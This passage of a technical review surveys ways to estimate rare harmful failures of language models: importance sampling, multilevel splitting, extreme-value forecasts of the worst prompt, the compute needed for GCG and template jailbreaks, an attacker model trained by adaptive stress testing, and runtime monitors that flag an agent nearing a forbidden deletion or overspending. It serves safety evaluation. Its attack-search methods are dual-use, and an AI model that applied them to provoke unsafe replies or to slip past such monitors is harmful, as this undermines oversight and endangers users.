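Both importance-sampling methods did better on average than both forms of activation extrapolation at every model size. Even the best results are modest, because an average loss of about 1.5 is slightly worse than overestimating every probability tenfold. Recombining the activations worked better with more compute, but its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the two parts being recombined are not really independent.

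They are still interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails when failing inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random.

They also note that any search for failing prompts can become an importance-sampling method if the tester can compute the weights. Each weight is the prompt's probability under the distribution of interest divided by the probability that the search would propose it. An ordinary jailbreak search records neither probability, so its success rate can't be converted into a failure rate for users.

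### Failures that take thousands of replies to appear

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study the failure probability of individual prompts. They sampled 10,000 replies to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests under greedy decoding, but 74.0 percent of them received at least one in 10,000 samples. The corresponding shares were 1.0 and 27.1 percent for Phi-4, and 0.3 and 17.9 percent for Olmo 3 7B. For some requests, the first harmful reply appears only after 10,000 or more samples.

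More sampling also changed the ranking of models. Llama 3.1 8B initially failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but it failed on more after over 1,000 replies per request.

These counts depend on StrongREJECT's judge, and with 10,000 replies per request even very rare false alarms matter. Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem, because it estimates how often the judge flags a reply.

Angell and colleagues use as their proposal a version of the same model altered to refuse less often. A very unsafe version would produce many failures, but its replies might be so unlike the original model's that the weights would vary wildly. They therefore blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, then use the original model alone after the first part of the reply. Tokens after the switch have the same probability under the proposal and the original model, so only the earlier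 tokens affect the weight. This suits refusals, which models usually begin in their first few words. An automated procedure uses a tenth of the requests to choose how far to alter the model, how much to blend and when to switch.

The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 replies from the original model would contain no failure 95 percent of the time. The method also worked for estimating rates of flattery and made-up facts in replies to harmless questions, and its advantage was larger where these were rarer.

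The comparison with direct sampling can't confirm Angell and colleagues' smallest estimates, some of which are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². With 10,000 direct samples, a failure probability of one in 10,000 produces one failure on average, and they left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures.

Another language model then paraphrased the requests, with no attempt to make them more effective. For Phi-4, a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated failure probability of about one in a million, but the highest among its 25 paraphrases was 0.19. A thousand replies to the original question would almost certainly all be harmless. The resulting upper bound of 0.3 percent on the failure probability would be correct for that wording but far too low for the paraphrase.

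### Reaching rarer events

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the proposal model instead of choosing it from a small family, and they need no examples of the failure to do so. A yes-or-no definition of failure provides no gradient, so they use a smooth surrogate score to make failures more common. The surrogate affects only which replies they sample, and they still count failures using the original definition. Training also penalises the proposal for moving too far from the original model, with a strength that depends on how uneven the importance weights have become.

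They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, choosing events whose probabilities they could establish independently. For one group of events, in which particular tokens appear in the output, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, including training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 percent of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. If the estimate was 10⁻⁸, the true probability could therefore be anywhere from about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. In the same tests, the method of Dorman and colleagues, which explores replies by repeatedly changing parts of them, found no instances of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

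The weighted-ensemble method of Liu and colleagues needs no proposal model. It starts, say, 100 replies from the original model, each with a weight of 0.01. At a checkpoint, it groups the partial replies by how likely they look to end in failure. Suppose two look more likely to fail than the other 98. The method then draws 50 copies at random from each group and divides the group's total weight equally among them. Each copy from the group of two gets 0.02 / 50 = 0.0004, and each copy from the group of 98 gets 0.98 / 50 = 0.0196. If five copies from the first group end in failure and none from the second do, the estimated probability of failure is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

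Every token still comes from the original model, so the tester never has to correct for a difference between two models. Liu and colleagues also note that the same replies give an unbiased estimate even if the tester later changes the definition of failure. A proposal model built for the old definition may rarely produce the new kind of failure.

### Rare-event sampling in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, return to Wu and Hilton's single-token problem. They use adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If s is a score that reaches zero when the event happens, and L₁ < L₂ < … < 0 are intermediate levels, then

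P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ last level).

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more likely steps, each reaching a higher level of a score that measures closeness to failure, and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Nine steps with a probability of 0.1 each give 10⁻⁹. The algorithm starts with a population of samples, discards those below the first level, copies the rest and moves the copies slightly without letting them drop back below that level. It then chooses a higher level and repeats.

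The copies have to move in small steps, which is difficult with text, so Parulekar and Liu move the model's final activations instead. Their score is the logit of the chosen token minus the highest logit of any other token. It is sound in the same sense as 100 − speed, because it is positive exactly when the model picks the chosen token. This score is available only because the event is a single token, and an event such as "real help with a harmful request" has no logit.

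They also criticise the earlier evaluation. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, and the importance-sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens because they found no failing input. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A real tester could not make this correction, because the true probabilities are what the method is supposed to estimate. The success of importance sampling in the earlier table may depend partly on the correction.

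Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better, because it tends to overestimate. A tester looking for catastrophic risks might therefore prefer it, despite its false alarms.

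The true probabilities are uncertain too, because an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion trials, which leaves a relative error of about 48 percent. More fundamentally, the sampler can reach activations that no actual prompt produces. Errors in its fitted distribution of activations also carry over into the estimate. Parulekar and Liu therefore present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a safety certificate.

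### Forecasting the worst prompt at deployment

A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know about the worst of the next 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a prompt's failure probability its elicitation probability. They apply extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to a small set of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probabilities in a larger one.

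Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Their scaling relation is

−log Q(n) = c · n^(−k),

where c and k are positive constants. To fit it, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The relation then becomes a straight line in log n, with slope k, which they fit to the ten highest scores in the test sample.

For example, suppose that Q is 10⁻⁸ for the top prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the top prompt in 1,000. With base-10 logarithms, −log Q falls from 8 to 4, so it halves whenever n grows tenfold. The forecast for −log Q is therefore 2 for the top prompt in 10,000 (a probability of 0.01) and 1 for the top prompt in 100,000 (a probability of 0.1). Sampling one reply to each of the first 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no failures.

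In the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72 percent of the time. The paper reports 86 percent for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

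The extreme-value method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If the 72 percent figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

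Most of these figures are based on the probability of one fixed harmful statement, a form of target-string likelihood, because measuring true elicitation probabilities by sampling takes a lot of compute. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies per prompt and counted those containing a revealing keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

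Angell and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities with importance sampling instead. They estimated the failure probabilities of 30 percent of their paraphrased requests and predicted the worst cases among the rest fairly well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most of the "unseen" prompts were rewordings of requests they had already tested.

The forecasts assume that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They also assume that the few highest scores already follow the straight line. The fit uses only ten points, so one unusual prompt can change the forecast considerably. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would cover six.

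A forecast for the worst prompt doesn't capture the total risk. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n and each gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n).

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each prompt, a million prompts give a 63 percent chance of at least one failure, even though no single prompt is likely to cause one. Prompts found by optimisation would not help estimate this chance. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss common ones if it explores the wrong kinds of prompt.

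### Effort to first failure

If a model fails on a prompt with probability p, it takes 1/p independent replies on average to get the first failure, so the expected number of attempts gives the same information as p. When an attack searches over many prompts, the expected number also depends on the attack, and attempts can require very different amounts of computation. One step of GCG may test more than a hundred edited prompts, while a template attack just inserts the request into ready-made text.

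In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore measure effort in computing operations. They borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where it means the computation needed to break a system. They gave each attack up to ten steps per request and plotted the share of requests on which it succeeded against the average computation spent. They then used this curve to find the computation needed to succeed on half the requests. The table shows some of their results on HarmBench, in trillions of operations.

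| Model | Attack | Success within ten steps | Computation to break half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | GCG | 100% | 59.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | Templates | 100% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | GCG | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GCG | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Templates | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Templates | 94% | 22.8 |

The first two rows have the same attack success rate, but GCG needs more than six times as much computation. GCG also needs 20 times as much computation to break the larger Qwen model as the smaller one. Most of this increase comes from the larger model's size rather than better resistance, since it has about 15 times as many parameters and each step takes correspondingly more computation. An attacker still needs that extra computation, but it would be wrong to credit the part due to size to safety training.

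If an attack never breaks half the requests, Ehghaghi and colleagues list the computation it needs as infinite. They did this for GCG on Qwen3 4B, where the attack's success rate was 36 percent. But they ran GCG for only ten steps, while Geisler and colleagues ran it for 500, so "infinite" here means only that ten steps were not enough. If the judge wrongly labels a response as harmful, the attack ends early and the model looks easier to break than it is.

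### Verdicts, margins and guidance

Once the tester has set an acceptable failure probability t, most of these estimates can provide a pass-or-fail verdict and a margin. If t = 0.001 and a prompt produces 30,000 replies without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure probability p(x) is 0.0001. On the logarithmic scale introduced earlier, r(x) = log t − log p(x), the prompt passes with a margin of at least 1. This calculated margin has up to a 5 percent chance of overstating the true one, which never happens in STL.

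| Measure | Verdict | Margin | Guide for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sample | Yes, with stated confidence, if the bound is below t | Lower bound, for the distribution sampled | No, since all clean prompts look alike |
| Importance sampling or weighted ensemble | Estimated | Estimated, but may be too large if the sample misses a kind of failure | Possible, but expensive |
| Activation-space sampling | Estimated, for single-token events | Estimated, and dependent on the fitted distribution | Guides the sampler through activations, not prompts |
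| Extreme-value forecast | Forecast for a whole deployment | Forecast | Can help choose where to search |
| Effort to first failure | Only for a given attack and budget | In queries or computation | No, since it is known only after a success |

Jones and colleagues tested whether forecasts could help a tester with a fixed budget choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack prompts. The forecasts picked the better model 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

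Importance sampling could guide a search more directly, as Angell and colleagues suggest, because it can rank two prompts even when ordinary samples from both contain no failures. But GCG, as Geisler and colleagues ran it, compares 512 edited prompts at every step. At 500 replies per prompt, a single step would take 256,000 replies, so it would be practical to make such estimates only for a few promising prompts.

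## Attempts to compute a robustness value for systems built on language models

Several research groups have borrowed methods from control engineering to look for a guide that takes less computation than estimating failure probability. They still need a substitute for the robustness value when a language model only writes text. When the model drives a simulated car or spends money, part of its behaviour is numerical, and signal temporal logic (STL) can score that part like any other signal.

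### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification looks for any failure, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) points out that a tester can almost always cause a failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment. Such a crash rarely happens and no driver could avoid it, so an engineer learns little about the test car from it.

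The method treats the environment as an opponent. At each time step, a reinforcement learning program chooses a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. The engineer supplies a model p(x | s) of how likely each disturbance is when the simulator is in state s. The program's reward is

R = R_E, if the run ends in a failure,

R = −d, if the run ends without one,

R = log p(x | s), at every earlier step.

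Here R_E is a fixed bonus, and d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure. The total for a run is therefore

Σ_t log p(x_t | s_t) + R_E for a failing run, and Σ_t log p(x_t | s_t) − d for a passing one.

Because R_E is fixed, the failing run with the highest total is the most likely one. If the gap between R_E and −d is large enough, the program prioritizes finding any failure over finding a likely one. A more severe failure does not add to the total.

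The method needs a graded measure for the miss distance, which the engineer has to invent. Lee and colleagues allow a large constant penalty instead, but they say a suitable distance can greatly speed up the search because it distinguishes between passing runs.

Suppose two aircraft miss each other by 5,000 feet in calm conditions, and by 600 feet when one pilot turns sharply. The log-likelihoods of the disturbances add up to −50 in the first run and −120 in the second. Subtracting the miss distance d in feet gives totals of −5,050 and −720, so the near miss scores higher. With a constant penalty instead of d, the calm run scores higher by 70. The calm run also scores higher if d is in miles, with totals of −50.9 and −120.1. This is the same scale problem as before, now between distance and likelihood.

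Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, write that without a miss distance, the program may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never find a failure. They simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing the road and did not give the search the distance between them. Go-Explore, an algorithm for problems in which rewards give little guidance, still found failures in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve. A better search method can therefore make up for some of the missing guidance.

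Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. A failure was a near mid-air collision, which Corso and colleagues define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For d, Lee and colleagues used the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

This distance is not sound, because it can be smaller when the aircraft satisfy the rule than when they violate it. Aircraft 400 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically satisfy the rule at a distance of 421 feet, while aircraft 450 and 50 feet apart violate it at 453 feet. The STL values for those two moments, 30 and −50, rank them correctly. The flaw does little harm here, because the simulator checks the rule separately and awards the bonus only for a real failure.

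The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters. Random sampling with equal computing time found none. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the search had missed a failure or none was possible from that starting position.

They also extended the method to compare two systems. It runs both in parallel and rewards the search when the first fails and the second does not. If neither fails, the reward includes −d₁ + d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the miss distances of the first and second systems, so the search needs both values. In 2,700 encounters, it found 39 near collisions that the older TCAS system caused and ACAS X avoided, about 39 percent more than it found with the roles reversed. A developer could compare two versions of a language model in the same way if there were a miss distance for text.

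### Applying the method to text

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, applied adaptive stress testing to language models that continue a conversation. Each test begins with a harmless exchange from Reddit. An attacker model adds a passage, the model being tested continues it, and this repeats for three turns. The attacker's reward for a turn is

α · U(reply) + ζ · U(passage and reply) + γ · (1/n) · log P(passage | conversation),

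where n is the number of tokens in the passage, and α, ζ and γ are weights. U is the probability of "unsafe" according to Llama Guard 3, one of the classifiers that Eiras and colleagues tested. The second term covers cases in which the passage and the reply are each harmless but become unsafe together.

The third term rewards natural text. It uses the tested model's own probabilities to represent likely disturbances, which makes sense for a system that continues conversations. But it averages over tokens, whereas the method of Lee and colleagues adds up the log-likelihoods. If every token has a probability of 0.05, a passage of 10 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹³ and one of 40 tokens about 10⁻⁵², yet both get the same reward. The search therefore favours fluent passages, which are not necessarily the most likely.

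U replaces both the miss distance and the failure bonus. In the aircraft tests, a poorly chosen distance measure could slow the search but could not turn a safe encounter into a collision. Here, if Llama Guard wrongly rates a reply as unsafe, that error misguides the search and the reply still counts as a success. Hardy and colleagues treat 0.5 as the boundary between safe and unsafe, so the sign of U − 0.5 is correct only when the classifier is, and its magnitude measures the classifier's confidence.

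The weighted sum also does not prioritize failure over fluency. With γ = 0.25, raising a passage's average log-probability from −5 to −3 adds 0.5 to its score, while an unsafe reply can add at most 1 through the first term. A fluent passage with a borderline reply can therefore score higher than a less fluent one with a clearly unsafe reply.

Hardy and colleagues sampled two passages at each turn, let the tested model reply to both, and trained the attacker to prefer the passage with the higher reward. Both models began as copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares the trained attacker with other sources of passages. Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, so lower values mean more natural text.

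| Source of the passages | Replies with U above 0.5 | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on prompts known to provoke toxic text | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier trained attacker | 5.7% | 4.42 |
| Hostile dialogues written by people | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without further training | 2.6% | 3.07 |

ASTPrompter had more than five times the success rate of the next best method, and its passages were only slightly less natural. Hardy and colleagues also describe its prompts as 2.1 times more likely. That figure matches the gap to AdvPrompter but is a per-token ratio, so for 20-token passages the gap would be a factor of about three million. All the figures come from a single training run, and the classifier used to train the attacker also measured its success.

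Raising γ made the passages more natural and less effective. Yet for every method, the most natural passages led to unsafe replies most often. A search that doesn't account for naturalness may therefore miss failures that are both likely and easy to cause.

Hardy and colleagues then trained an attacker from each of four models and tried each attacker against all four. Across the four targets, the average U of the replies was between 0.66 and 0.76 for the attacker built from Mistral 7B and between 0.06 and 0.07 for the one built from TinyLlama. The attacker mattered much more than the target. A developer who had used only the TinyLlama attacker would have concluded that all four models were quite safe.

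### Stress-testing models that drive

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues applied the method to language models that drive in a simulator. The model reads a description of the traffic, including the position, speed, acceleration and lane of each nearby vehicle, and picks one of five actions, such as accelerating or merging left.

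The search changes the description of the traffic but not the traffic itself. It can remove one kind of measurement, add noise, shuffle the details, drop the worked examples, or switch the instructions between conservative and aggressive driving. These options give 240 possible settings for each moment of traffic. The model makes five decisions under each new setting, and tree search looks for changes that make the decisions more undesirable.

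Chakraborty and colleagues tried three scores for undesirability. Two measure how much the five decisions disagree. One of these is the Shannon entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = −(1 / log 5) · Σ_a (c_a / 5) · log(c_a / 5),

where c_a is the number of times the model chose action a. If four decisions agree and one differs, H is 0.31. If all five differ, it is 1. The third score is the negative of the average reward that the simulator gives for the decisions. The simulator rewards high speed and penalises collisions.

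None of the three scores measures the distance to a crash. The entropy is 0 if all five decisions are to accelerate into the car ahead, and 1 if the five decisions are five different safe actions. The third score registers a collision, but until one happens it rates a slow car as worse than a fast one. When Chakraborty and colleagues used the results during ten drives with Qwen 3 8B, the settings that this score rated as desirable brought higher rewards at individual steps but also led to crashes because the car was going fast. The entropy made no clear difference to the driving reward.

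The study does show how unstable the decisions are. In tests of nearly all the settings for 20 moments of traffic, Llama 3.2 3B chose three or more different actions in 61 percent of settings, Dolphin 3.0 8B in 53 percent and Qwen in 24 percent. Entropy-guided searches that visited only a quarter of the settings found such disagreement in 61 to 64 percent of the visited settings for Llama, 51 to 54 percent for Dolphin and 18 to 27 percent for Qwen.

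Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial search is enough to characterise a model. But a random quarter of the settings would, on average, have the same share of disagreement as the whole. These figures therefore show that a small sample can represent the full set, but not that the entropy led the search towards worse settings.

### Scoring the drive instead of the text

The same simulator could provide a real robustness value, because it tracks the position of every vehicle. Suppose the requirement is that the gap to the nearest car always stay above 2 metres. The robustness value is then the smallest gap during the drive minus 2, so smallest gaps of 30, 3 and 0.5 metres give values of 28, 1 and −1.5. The sign correctly shows whether the drive met the requirement, and the magnitude is the margin in metres. The calculation doesn't depend on whether a language model chose the actions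 or how it explained them.

To compute this value, the tester has to let the simulation continue after each decision. Chakraborty and colleagues froze the traffic and scored single decisions, which takes less computation. But a decision to accelerate may not lead to a crash until several seconds later, and by then the model may have decided to brake.

Because of sampling, five runs of the same description may produce drives with values of 10, 10, 10, 10 and −2. The average is 7.6, although one drive broke the requirement. The lowest value shows the failure, but it tends to fall as the tester adds runs, so it is only comparable between descriptions run the same number of times. The share of negative values estimates the failure probability but does not reflect the size of the margins. A tester can use the margins to guide the search and report the share of failures as the result.

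As in any falsification problem, the margin measures the drive, not the input. But here, just shuffling the order of the details in a description often changed the models' decisions, and a different decision can lead to a completely different drive. In a search over descriptions, the score is therefore sound but may jump from one description to the next.

### An agent with a budget and a forbidden action

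Software agents have fewer physical quantities to measure, but some of their limits are numerical. Suppose an agent orders office supplies and must never spend more than $500 in total or delete a customer record.

If an agent makes purchases of $120, $200 and $150, the running total reaches $470, and the requirement "always, total ≤ 500" has a robustness value of 30. A run that spends $510 has a value of −10. As with a speed limit, the value is how far the run stayed under the limit or, if negative, how far it went over.

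A tester can score a run as +1 if the agent never deletes a record and −1 if it does, but the size of this score has no meaning because a deletion either happens or doesn't. A run in which the agent never opens the customer database gets +1, and so does a run in which it finds a record, prepares the command to delete it and stops only because a confirmation message appears.

The choice of 1 also affects the combined requirement. STL takes the smaller value for "and", so a run that deletes nothing gets 1 whether it spends $470 (the smaller of 30 and 1) or $100 (the smaller of 400 and 1). Spending doesn't affect this combined score until the agent is within a dollar of its limit. If the tester uses +1,000 and −1,000 instead, the two runs get 30 and 400, and the search can make progress towards overspending, though it still gets no guidance towards a deletion.

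A tester can add that guidance by hand, for example by awarding points when the agent opens the database or prepares a deletion. With access to the model's weights, the tester could also use the probability that the next action is a deletion, which might be 0.2 in the second run and nearly zero in the first. As with ATheNA's handwritten scores, neither measure has to be sound, because the tester can still check the log of actions to see whether the agent deleted anything.

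Even the numerical margin is less reassuring for an agent than for a car, because an agent can place a $40 order or order ten chairs instead of one in a single step, while a car can't gain 30 mph in an instant. A third requirement, such as "buy only what the office needs", would need a judge to decide whether the agent had met it.

### The probability of reaching a forbidden state

When a requirement has no numerical margin, engineers can use probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to reach a forbidden state. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to text, following only the most probable continuations of a prompt.

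Such a calculation can give firm bounds. If the continuations it followed to the end have a total probability of m, and the harmful ones among them have a total probability of h, then the failure probability p satisfies

h ≤ p ≤ h + (1 − m),

because the continuations it left out are at best all harmless and at worst all harmful. Suppose m is 0.9 and the limit on p is 0.01. If h is 0.03, the model breaks the limit. If h is 0.002, p could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.102, and the verdict is open. In this example, the tester can confirm a violation but would have to follow more than 99 percent of the probability to confirm a pass. The verdict is sound only with respect to the judge, and the margin is a difference in probability.

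An agent may have too many possible action sequences to follow in this way. One solution is to group its situations into a few abstract states and estimate how often it moves from one to another. Suppose the office agent opened the customer database in 10 percent of past runs and deleted a record in 20 percent of those. Its chance of a deletion is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 at the start of a run and 0.2 once it has opened the database.

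A runtime monitor could use these numbers to stop the agent before it does damage. With an acceptable probability of 0.05 and the logarithmic margin r = log t − log p, the robustness value is 0.4 at the start and −0.6 after the agent opens the database. This measure applies the partial-reply failure probability to actions. It changes as the agent works, so it can also guide a search towards a forbidden action.

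A negative value here means that a deletion may follow. It doesn't show whether a particular run broke the requirement, since four out of five runs that reach the database would still end without a deletion. The estimate also depends on which situations the monitor groups together. If half the visits to the database are routine lookups that never lead to a deletion, the other half must lead to one 40 percent of the time, but a monitor that treats them as one state reports 0.2 for both. A search for failures makes the estimate less reliable, because it can move the agent into situations that were rare or absent in the runs used to estimate the probabilities.

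### STL applied to a model's confidence

Text has one numerical signal that changes over time, the probability of each token. In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) split a model's reasoning into steps and average the token probabilities within each step. An STL formula can then score the resulting confidence signal.

For example, suppose four steps have average probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.92, and the formula is "always, confidence ≥ 0.6". The robustness value ρ is 0.70 − 0.6 = 0.1. Mao and colleagues convert this value into an estimated probability that the answer is correct,

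p̂ = σ(αρ + β),

where σ is the sigmoid and α and β are learned numbers. With α = 10 and β = 0, the estimate is 0.73.

A procedure adapted from TeLEx automatically searches for formulas that separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and a small neural network then adjusts the thresholds for each question. The formulas for incorrect answers were much more alike across sets of questions than those for correct answers.

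The robustness value is sound for the formula, and its margin gives the usual guarantee against small changes in confidence. But the formula concerns only the model's confidence, which can stay high throughout a wrong answer or accurate instructions for something harmful. The thresholds also change with the question, so a margin of 0.1 on one question isn't comparable with the same margin on another.

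The estimates were often well calibrated. On CLadder, a set of reasoning questions, the average gap between Qwen3 8B's estimated and actual accuracy was 0.035, compared with 0.200 when Mao and colleagues averaged the token probabilities. With Llama 3 8B the gap was 0.009. But the Brier score in that test was 0.233, only slightly better than the 0.25 a predictor gets by always answering 0.5, so the estimates barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones despite being well calibrated.

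The ranking was correspondingly weak. When Mao and colleagues varied the number of formulas, the best version scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even if the score were used only to search for wrong answers, the search would often pick a prompt answered correctly over one answered incorrectly.

### Sensitivity near a change in behaviour

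*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the boundary between safe refusals and unsafe replies using a quantity called first-order loss (FOL, not to be confused with first-order logic).

The search adjusts a prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. Its main objective rises as answers become more likely and refusals less likely. FOL is the size of that objective's gradient multiplied by a fixed radius, so it measures how sharply the objective changes around the current point. One version favours inputs with a low FOL, and another favours those with a high FOL.

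An input with a steeper slope can be farther from the boundary. Suppose the boundary lies where the objective reaches 0. An input with an objective of −10 and a slope of 2 is about 5 units away, while one with an objective of −1 and a slope of 0.5 is about 2 units away. To estimate the distance, a tester would need the slope and the objective value at which the model's behaviour changes, and that value is unknown. FOL is also never negative, so its sign can't serve as a verdict. Wu and colleagues themselves say that it does not estimate the distance to a model's safety boundary.

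FOL does carry some information about sensitivity. A test applied small random changes to the inputs from both versions of the search and measured how often a judge's verdict changed. With the largest changes, the verdict flipped for 39.3 percent of the high-FOL inputs and 12.5 percent of the low-FOL ones on the paper's own prompts, and for 46.4 and 16.1 percent on prompts from another benchmark. The flip rate is closer to a margin than FOL is, because it describes what happens within a given radius. But it comes from a sample of changes, so a flip rate of zero would not guarantee that every change within that radius is safe.

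The radius is also hard to interpret, because a point between two tokens' embeddings may not correspond to any text. When Wu and colleagues converted their optimised inputs into real prompts, the attack success rate fell from 37.1 to 30.3 percent on average. A tester who knew the exact distance between embeddings still could not work out how many words of a prompt must change before the model fails.
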